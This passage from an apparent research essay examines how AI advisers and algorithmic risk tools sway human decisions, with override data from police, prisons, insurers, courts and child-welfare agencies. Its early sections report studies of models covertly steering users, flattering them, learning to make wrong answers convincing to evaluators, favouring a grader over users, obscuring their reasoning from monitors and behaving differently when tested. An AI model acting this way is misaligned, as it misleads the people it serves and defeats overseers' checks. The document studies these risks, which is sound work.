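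People also stood by their choices. After choosing, they could swap the book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept it about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship and could decide again, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. The stakes were low, since any of the books might have been a pleasant read, but people who are content with a choice have little reason to ask how they came to make it.

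Writing assistants can have a similar effect on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested the next words and had secretly been set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. An official who drafts a memo with such an assistant may come to defend its slant as her own view. A record of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this influence, because the assistant never recommended a decision.

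### Where an adviser's goal could come from

In all of these experiments, a person gave the model its goal. A sponsor or a government can do this with one sentence in a model's hidden instructions. A misaligned adviser would have to get its goal some other way, most likely from training that rewards a model for answers people approve of.

Such training can produce flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists harm from flattery among the effects of chatbots that surprised most observers.

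Users tend to like flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. In Oberman's model of growing reliance, flattery lowers approval of the adviser at first, so only a patient adviser uses it. These ratings suggest that flattery can raise approval immediately.

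Flattery pushes people further in the direction they were already going, so an adviser that flatters two officials with opposite views encourages both and steers toward neither view. An adviser with a fixed goal can steer by flattering only the people who already share that goal. The petition experiments suggest that these people are also the easiest to move to action.

Training a model on human approval can also teach it to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed this with models that are now several generations old. Human evaluators had a few minutes to judge each answer. After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone,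 but the training rewarded whatever a hurried evaluator would accept. An official with forty files to sign is in much the same position as those evaluators.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reported in July 2026 by Højmark and colleagues from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether models learn to seek approval for its own sake. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader, the process that scores its answers, would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward.

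This is some of the best evidence that training can pull a model's aims away from those of the people it serves. It doesn't show that commercial models behave this way, since companies add safety training and the experimenters created the conflict between grader and user. Wanting to please a grader is also different from wanting a particular policy or more influence over a ministry. A model that seeks high scores would tell overseers whatever scores well, which might be the truth if they check carefully, so this goal makes its advice dangerous mainly where they can't check.

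Researchers have also told models to mislead their overseers, and the models have sometimes succeeded, which demonstrates an ability but not an inclination.

### Whether anyone could tell

Someone who reads a single answer can't easily detect a slant in it, as the book buyers show. A model's developers and auditors can also examine its reasoning, which current models often write out before they answer. A monitor, either a person or another AI system, can search that text for signs of a hidden aim. If the bookshop's chatbot wrote "this customer would prefer the other novel, but I should push the sponsored one", the monitor could flag the conversation even if the customer noticed nothing.

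Reading a system's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the leading systems increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning. Slanted advice may be harder to detect in a system's reasoning than a forbidden action, because leaving out one option takes very little reasoning.

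Testing a model before release can miss slanted advice if the model recognises the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models distinguish between tests and real use more often than they did a year earlier. A slanted adviser that gave balanced answers whenever it recognised a test would pass, and its buyers would learn of the slant only after they started using it.

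### One opinion and a whole institution

Shifting one person's opinion once doesn't show that an AI system could steer an institution. A ministry takes months over a large decision, listens to several advisers and keeps records of what it did, and none of the experiments includes these conditions.

Persuasion weakens a great deal over time. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after an AI or a human had tried to change their opinions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a budget took a year to pass through three committees, most of such a shift would fade before the process ended. But the effect has no time to fade when an official signs a few minutes after reading the advice, as a bail commissioner does.

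Repetition could make up for some of the decay. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their earlier study that about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose an official consults an adviser monthly, each conversation moves her by 12 points, and 40 per cent of her total shift survives until the next one. The shift after each conversation then approaches the value s at which

s = 12 + 0.4s, which gives s = 20.

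This assumes that the tenth conversation is as effective as the first, which nobody has tested. People may tire of an argument or notice that the adviser always makes it.

Limited attention protects the public from AI persuasion more than it protects officials. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI manipulation of elections, which many people thought imminent, has not materialised. One reason may be that few voters would spend ten minutes or so discussing policy with a chatbot unless they were paid to, as participants in the experiments were. But officials who use an AI adviser read its advice as part of their job.

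Rival advisers are a stronger protection, because one can supply what another leaves out. Their value depends on how different they are. Two departments that use the same model to argue opposite sides may both miss an option that it never raises. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers would gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. They also mention that misaligned systems might persuade their auditors. In that case, auditors would need evidence from outside the conversation.

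Records of people's choices can reveal covert steering. Suppose the bookshop keeps a list of what 50 customers bought after talking to the covert chatbot. Without steering, about 10 would have chosen a sponsored book. With it, about 20 do, a result that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The shop's accountant could therefore detect what most of the customers missed, but only by knowing which books to count. If the chatbot's preference is unknown and the accountant tests a thousand possible slants, about one of them will look equally suspicious by chance. Finding the real one then takes far more than 50 sales, which a bookshop can collect in a week. A ministry that awards four large contracts a year would need more than a decade to accumulate even 50 decisions.

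## How often recommendations are overridden in practice

Police officers, prison staff, insurers and doctors make thousands of decisions a week with advice from software, and their systems often record whether they followed it. Recorded override rates range from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. People often cite these rates to show whether the person or the software is in control, though some of the rates are based on very little evidence.

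Spain's interior ministry runs VioGén, which scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. Eticas audited the system without access to its code or data, and its *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) reports that police leave 95 per cent of scores unchanged. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which rates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, break the terms of leave or become violent in custody. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that the RisCanvi result matches the staff's decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* (2020) describes a score that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. The digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation reported that counsellors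 changed the category in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

Doctors often override hospital software that warns them about risky prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found a rate of 53 per cent in American clinics. Among language-model tools, coding assistants routinely record whether users accept their suggestions. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal et al., 2025) reported that the company's developers accepted a third of the assistant's suggestions.

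The news organisation ProPublica obtained figures on how fast doctors at the American insurer Cigna sign the denials that software proposes, but not on how many of these proposed denials they reject.

| System | Years | Who decides | Cases | Rejected or changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Study from 2014 | Police officers | Not stated | About 5% | Eticas |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | About 2021 | Prison staff | None counted (official's estimate) | 5% or less | AlgorithmWatch |
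| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Tool used 2014–2019 | Job-centre counsellors | Not stated | Under 1% | Panoptykon Foundation |
| Drug-safety alerts, several countries | Up to 2006 | Clinicians | 17 papers | 49–96% | Van der Sijs and colleagues |
| Prescribing alerts, US clinics | 2009–2011 | Prescribers | 157,483 alerts | 53% | Nanji and colleagues |
| GitHub Copilot, one US company | Published 2025 | Software developers | Over 400 developers | 67% | Bakal and colleagues |
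| PxDx claim denials, Cigna, US | Two months of 2022 | Company doctors | Over 300,000 denials | Unknown (1.2 seconds per case) | ProPublica |

### What the low rates leave out

The 95 per cent figure for VioGén is a single measurement repeated by several sources. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas cites a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cites Eticas, noting that its data were limited. Eticas also writes at one point that 95 per cent of *officers* left the score alone. That is a different claim from 95 per cent of scores being left alone, which could be true even if every officer changed one score in twenty.

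Since 2019, VioGén has also had a second scale, which measures the risk of homicide and automatically raises some scores that would otherwise be low. The software may now make corrections that officers used to make by hand, so the override rate could fall without anyone trusting the score more. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025) has since introduced another protocol.

Officers can raise a VioGén score but never lower it, according to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a study by academics in Valencia. They therefore can't correct most of the system's errors, which are scores that are too high. In one sample of 407 cases that the study discusses, VioGén rated 196 women as being at some risk, and 179 of them reported no new violence within three months, though police protection may have prevented some violence. It rated the other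 211 as being at no risk, and three of them reported new violence. An officer with perfect foresight would have had reason to raise only those three scores, or 1.4 per cent of the 211. By that standard, a change rate of 5 per cent is not obviously too low.

Police also influence the score when they fill in the form's 35 indicators. Officers interviewed by Martínez Garay and her colleagues said that nearly all the indicators require judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An officer who is worried about a woman can choose the higher-risk answer when in doubt, and the log will show no override. Polish counsellors had similar discretion. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how they asked people open questions and then chose the coded answers themselves, following ministry advice to keep the questionnaire hidden. One question, about the main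 obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

Once the VioGén score is final, though, it determines the minimum protection that police must provide. The officer also writes a personal safety plan, but cannot use it to remove any of the prescribed measures. Much of the authority therefore lies with the ministry that set the weights and chose the measures for each risk level, and an officer who never overrides the score is partly just following orders. Judges who decide on restraining orders can see the same score but are free to give it little weight.

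The Catalan figure is weaker evidence still, because it is an official's impression of how often two results match. They can match often simply because most prisoners get the same rating. The error rates in Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit commissioned by the Catalan authorities, imply that the full version of RisCanvi rates roughly 11 per cent of prisoners as high risk for violent reoffending. A member of staff who rated every prisoner "not high" without reading the files would therefore agree with it about 89 per cent of the time.

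Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. The similar accuracy makes it easier to believe that staff agree with it on the merits. But if experts would be harsher on their own, some of the agreement probably comes from the tool changing their decisions.

An agreement rate also covers only cases somebody scored. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either not assessed them or let the assessment expire after six months.

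### Why doctors dismiss so many alerts

A police officer accepts the VioGén score by doing nothing. A doctor who sees a drug alert has already chosen a drug, so following the advice means stopping to reconsider and perhaps writing a new prescription, while dismissing it usually takes a click. A developer can also ignore a line of suggested code by continuing to type. People who always took the easier course would hardly ever override VioGén and would override nearly every drug alert. The gap between the override rates, 5 per cent for VioGén and 96 per cent for drug alerts, may therefore depend less on trust than on which response requires work.

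Alerts are also often wrong, or right about something the doctor already knows. Suppose 95 of 100 alerts are irrelevant to the patient. A doctor who considers each one carefully dismisses 95, and a doctor who has stopped reading them dismisses all 100. An administrator who sees override rates of 95 and 100 per cent might well conclude that both doctors ignore the system, although the first acts on every relevant alert.

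Nanji and colleagues had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at almost the same rate, 77 and 78 per cent respectively. The reviewers considered 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. Similar override rates can therefore result from clinicians mostly dismissing irrelevant alerts or mostly missing useful ones.

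### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's PxDx system compares the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the software proposes a denial and a company doctor signs it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said 50 claims took 10 seconds. By comparison, +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing some military targets.

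Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not elaborate. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, the vast majority of these claims are paid automatically, and PxDx denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. Cigna added that nobody goes without care, because the review takes place after treatment.

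None of this explains what a doctor could examine in 1.2 seconds. The reply does suggest that, if the rule is only that certain codes must match, the people who wrote the list decided these claims in advance, and the doctor's signature supplies the medical review that many states require. Cigna also compared PxDx with processes at Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, but ProPublica notes that those processes stop wrongly coded claims and do not reject payment on medical grounds.

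An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than contesting it. Batch signing removed that cost. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying for every such test without review, and it estimated that the change would produce 17,800 denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. Paying a doctor to open each file would have used up much of that saving.

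### What changes the rate besides trust

Time pressure is the most obvious influence on how often people override recommendations. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The pressure also exists when the recommendation comes from a person. A former Cigna medical director describes colleagues who kept pace by pasting in the denial that a nurse had prepared, a habit known inside the company as "click and close". The account appears in an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations. In Spain, 2,839 officers were protecting more than 73,000 women in 2022, about 26 each. Eticas cites a suggestion that police question the score less as their workload grows.

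Paperwork can have the same effect. Suppose a counsellor has strong doubts about 4 recommendations in 100 and mild doubts about another 10. If she can change a recommendation with one click, she may change all 14. If she has to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval, she may change only the 4, even though her opinion of the tool is the same. In Poland, according to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The override rate there, under 1 per cent, is therefore weak evidence that counsellors believed the score.

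Officials can blame the system if they follow a bad recommendation, but they have only their own judgement to point to if they override a good one. Following the system doesn't protect them completely, though. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in 2022. Police accepted the score, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. After a case like that, officers might raise more scores for a while even if the software is no less accurate than before. Rules that let officers raise scores but not lower them strengthen the effect, because officers can never be blamed for lowering one.

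### Telling a check from a rubber stamp

Reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in how many mistakes they catch. For example, if a tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, two reviewers could each override 50 recommendations, a rate of 5 per cent. One might catch 40 of the mistakes, while the other, who picks cases at random to look diligent, catches two or three. A reviewer who overrides nothing could have read every file and found nothing wrong. Judges reject bail recommendations far more often than Spanish police change scores, but they may still be worse at spotting mistakes.

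Override records don't show how often people would have made the recommended decision without the advice. An office could measure this by having people record a decision before they see the advice. This takes time, and people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their own decision, so the office might do it only for a random sample of cases.

Planting errors in a system's recommendations can test whether the people reviewing them notice mistakes. An insurer could add 200 plainly valid claims to a batch of proposed denials, count how many its doctors approve, and pay the rest before any letters go out. Police could use invented files, since an error planted in a real one might lead them to tell a woman in danger that she was safe. The software's own mistakes can also be used as a test. Dribia found that the short screening version of RisCanvi did not rate as high risk any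 of the prisoners who later broke the terms of their leave within six months. Staff decisions in those cases would show whether they had caught anything the screening missed.

It is hard to judge an override by its outcome, because the override can change the outcome. Police who raise a score provide more protection, which may prevent the attack that would have proved them right. One study that Martínez Garay discusses found new violence in 13.6 per cent of cases with police protection, and among 38.7 per cent of 194 women whose cases police had closed despite some risk. The second group included only cases that police reopened after a new complaint, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of protection. But even a smaller effect would make good overrides look like false alarms.

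Evidence of wrong denials at Cigna comes mainly from appeals. One patient, a doctor, contested the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. According to a congressional letter reported by ProPublica, about 80 per cent of one set of Cigna denials were overturned, though it was unclear whether they were typical of the company's commercial plans. Appeals are a skewed sample because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a second doctor would never review most of these denials.

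## Judges and caseworkers using risk scores

To learn what officials would have decided without a recommendation, researchers have to withhold it in some cases or find cases where a rule or an accident kept officials from seeing it. Researchers have done both with American judges and child-protection workers. Their studies show how often officials would have made the recommended decision anyway, which override records do not.

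### From a criminal record to a recommendation

A local table converts the Public Safety Assessment's two six-point scores into a recommendation, with a cell for every combination of scores. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the table that New Jersey's courts published in 2018. Its cells run from green, for release on a promise to return, through several levels of monitoring to red. Some charges bypass the table; for a person accused of murder, the recommendation is "no release" whatever the scores.

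The local court, prosecutors and public defenders choose what the cells contain, so a recommendation combines a statistical estimate with a local decision about how much risk to accept. A judge may find the two hard to separate. Even the estimate alone can puzzle an experienced user. One judge told Yacoby and colleagues that a score of 2 for the risk of a new arrest made no sense for a defendant with one charge and no record. The likely reason was the defendant's age, because police rearrest young people more often.

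### A recommendation as cover

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges set bail quite differently after the law took effect, but only slightly more people got out of jail before trial. Both changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences also rose while the changes lasted. Stevenson mainly compares different periods, so other changes in the state could explain some of her findings.

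The economist Alex Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a much larger effect in the same state by asking a narrower question. Kentucky judges already had risk scores before June 2011, but from that month they also received a recommendation of lenient bail when the score was below a cut-off. If two defendants had the same score just below the cut-off, one arrested in May and the other in July, both judges would see that score, but only the second would also see a recommendation of leniency, which adds no information about the defendant.

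The recommendation nevertheless increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases. If judges had been lenient with 50 in 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient with 65 to 70. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out that the official tool advised release. The results are consistent with this account but don't prove it, since some judges may have been unsure which decision was appropriate for a given score.

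Either way, whoever chose the cut-off gained some control over bail. The two Kentucky studies are compatible, because an effect can be strong in a narrow band of cases and still small across the state. Stevenson's finding also suggests that the effect may not last.

### Sentencing and the problem of youth

Sentencing judges use risk scores too, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed them to, with warnings, in *State v. Loomis*. Virginia introduced a score in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk people from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects on felony sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

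One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more often than older ones and so get higher risk scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. A judge who spares the 19-year-old may agree entirely with the prediction but override the tool because her goal is broader than the one it was built for.

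Other departures are harder to defend. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that Virginia's judges also departed from the advice in ways that lengthened sentences for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the diversion advice, they would have imposed shorter sentences and imprisoned fewer people, but reoffending would have risen slightly. That estimate assumes that the people judges jailed would have behaved like released people with the same score. If judges jailed some of them because of a danger the score missed, full compliance would have led to more reoffending than estimated.

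### Two randomised trials

In the Dane County trial, a court employee gave the commissioner the PSA sheet whenever the case number ended in an even digit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* covers the first hearings of 1,891 people in the trial's first year. The commissioner received the sheet in half of these cases, but researchers could work out what it would have recommended in all of them.

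*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 people. Utah's judges made this first decision alone at a computer, without a hearing. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA. The percentages below come from the counts in the two papers.

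| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge required no cash, when the tool advised that | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Judge was stricter, when the tool advised that | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Judge required no cash, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by roughly 6 percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. Judges who saw it agreed with it 76 per cent of the time in Dane County and 48 per cent in Utah. These rates differ because Dane County's judges mostly agreed with the tool even without seeing it, while Utah's mostly didn't. An auditor with only the records of cases that included the PSA might wrongly conclude that it had far more control in Dane County. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that Dane County judges who had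 the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but that is the figure for judges who never saw it.

In Dane County, the sheet changed decisions in both directions, so overall use of cash bail stayed the same. In Utah, almost all the change came from recommendations to release. This fits Albright's idea that judges value a tool partly as cover for leniency. A simpler explanation is that Utah's judges were already strict in 85 per cent of the cases where the tool advised strictness, so the tool had little room to make them stricter.

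### Decisions that changed and outcomes that did not

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results from Dane County, which cover all 30 months. The sheet again moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, commissioners released 58 per cent on a signature without the sheet and 45 per cent with it. Most of the difference came from commissioners with the sheet setting bail of $500 or less more often.

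Police rearrested 28 per cent of people in the group with the sheet and 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial disparities. A tool can therefore influence a decision without measurably changing the outcome the decision is meant to control.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The type of bail may also make little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would stay out of trouble under one type of bail but not another. If so, even a perfect forecast could not have improved results much.

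It is difficult to judge whether the PSA sheet made decisions more accurate, because nobody sees what a person required to post cash would have done without that requirement. Random assignment partly solves this problem by making the two groups of defendants alike on average, so researchers can estimate the difference between the two error rates without fully observing either one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found no significant improvement. Following the PSA in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also produced worse decisions. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, helped to pay for this research, so the funder's interests are unlikely to explain the disappointing results.

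Using a trial in Utah, Imai and colleagues show that whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) seems beneficial depends on values as well as data. Judges with the PSA required cash bail less often, so the PSA looks better the more harm one attributes to unnecessary cash bail. Someone who cares only about preventing new arrests could reach a different conclusion from the same trial. A conventional risk score hides this choice because it predicts what people will do if released, without estimating whether bail would change their behavior.

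### Whether judges' overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a locally developed score before deciding on bail. Judges there are legally required to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, so it is easier to say what counts as a mistake than it is at sentencing, where a judge may properly weigh blame.

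The judges override 18 per cent of recommendations overall, including about 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. The release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points when a defendant's points just cross the cut-off between advice to release and advice to detain, so the tool still leads judges to jail a good many people they would otherwise release.

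Angelova and colleagues test whether overrides help by holding the number of releases constant. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate among the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The two rates are the same for a judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends but ranks defendants as it does, while a judge who ranks them less accurately has a higher rate.

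Some of the algorithm's 80 will be people the judge jailed, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Angelova and colleagues use the records of lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everybody below a given score had been released.

A study of 62 judges found that 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, without increasing the number of people released. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10 per cent, only about six judges, beat the algorithm.

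The six or so successful judges override the algorithm about as often as their colleagues do, and for defendants who look similar on paper, so an override rate would not identify them. They seem to differ in how they use facts that the algorithm doesn't consider. Less successful judges give too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings that pretrial officers add to the file. They also jail more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the less successful judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges reported giving more to mental health, addiction and money.

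Differences in the tools and in what was compared may explain why these results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where following the tool in every case would have made decisions worse. The city's score, which officials built and updated using data on local defendants, predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated algorithm, while the PSA hardly distinguished between people in Dane County. Angelova and colleagues also set aside how many people the tool would detain, whereas much of the PSA's failure in Dane County came from being too strict. We can't tell whether it is wise to defer to a tool without knowing how good it is in the place where it is used.

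### What judges say about the scores

Yacoby and colleagues asked eight judges in two states, all from districts that used the PSA, to think aloud as they decided invented bail cases. Most said they looked first at the charge and the criminal record. One claimed never to look at the recommendations in court and thought the tool worthless for domestic violence cases. Another accepted the recommendation when the scores were very low or very high, and studied the details only when they fell in the middle. A third followed the recommendation for the sake of consistency unless it differed greatly from their own view.

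Only one of the eight judges reported an instruction to comply, saying "I've been asked to defer to the PSA." A member of the research team had attended the training, where the instructors said that judges kept full discretion but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed its recommendations. This judge took the remark about evaluation as an instruction to comply, and described following recommendations even when they seemed demanding for the defendant. One account can't establish how common this misunderstanding is, but it shows that a judge can have full formal authority without feeling free to use it, and that evaluating a tool can itself increase compliance with it.

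To reveal how sensitive the tool was, the researchers also showed the judges how small changes to a defendant's record would have changed the recommendation. For example, one fewer missed court date might have led to lighter supervision. The judges at first mistook these changes for new facts about the defendant, and mostly ignored them after learning that they were hypothetical.

Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of what influences their decisions, particularly when admitting to deferring to a score might make them look dispensable. A judge who glances at a score and gives it no more thought may still set higher bail because of it.

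### How modest the effects on judges are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024) likewise says that the tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention, because judges often ignore them. Part of the evidence is a 2019 analysis in which Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies without random assignment. Its main estimate for imprisonment is an odds ratio of 0.63. If 30 per cent of people would have gone to jail or prison without a score, that would mean a sizeable drop, to about 21 per cent, with one. But more than half of the studies had serious weaknesses, so the estimate deserves little confidence, and the randomised trials suggest a smaller effect.

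Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges rely too much on the scores, and say this should calm fears of automation bias. The frequent overrides and the fading effect in Virginia partly support their view. But a judge can reject 30 per cent of recommendations and still accept wrong ones among the rest. Testing for automation bias requires scores that are known to be wrong, and the bail trials had none. A child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania accidentally produced some.

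### The hotline in Allegheny County

Since 2016, workers who screen calls about possible child neglect or abuse in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. It draws on records of births, public health insurance, mental health and drug treatment, jail and probation, and shows a score from 1 to 20. Workers then decide whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

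Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, defended the tool in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, arguing that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Families can't contest a score's part in the decision because, according to the Associated Press, the county doesn't tell them the score.

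For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Workers changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it meant going to a supervisor.

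The workers caught only part of the error, but nobody had told them there was a fault. They did better than participants in most of the laboratory experiments with planted mistakes, probably because they could compare the score with the caller's account and with what they found in the family's history. The students in the simulated cockpit also had accurate instruments to check against, but they were novices with several other tasks to do.

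Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), examined four years of the county's decisions and interviewed workers. If the county had followed the scores alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have exceeded the share of white children by 20 percentage points. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account.

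Rittenhouse (2026) compares decisions before and after the county adopted the tool and finds that the gap between Black and white children narrowed, both in investigations and in removals from home. This is compatible with the finding of Cheng and colleagues, who compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse compares them with workers who don't have it. On these figures, workers with the tool produced a smaller gap than either would have produced alone. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better decisions for the children, although Rittenhouse's analysis of errors suggests that both groups benefited.

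### A trial that measured harm to children

Predictions of a child's removal from home are hard to judge, because a high score can prompt an investigation that leads to the removal. The prediction then comes true partly because the agency acted on it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoids this problem by testing a similar tool against hospital records, which the child-protection agency does not control.

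Grimon and Mills's trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, read out the new reports and decided unanimously which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could also see a risk score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance of removal from home within two years, and a score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance. About 170 workers took part, whereas Grimon and Mills note that the published analysis of the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge.

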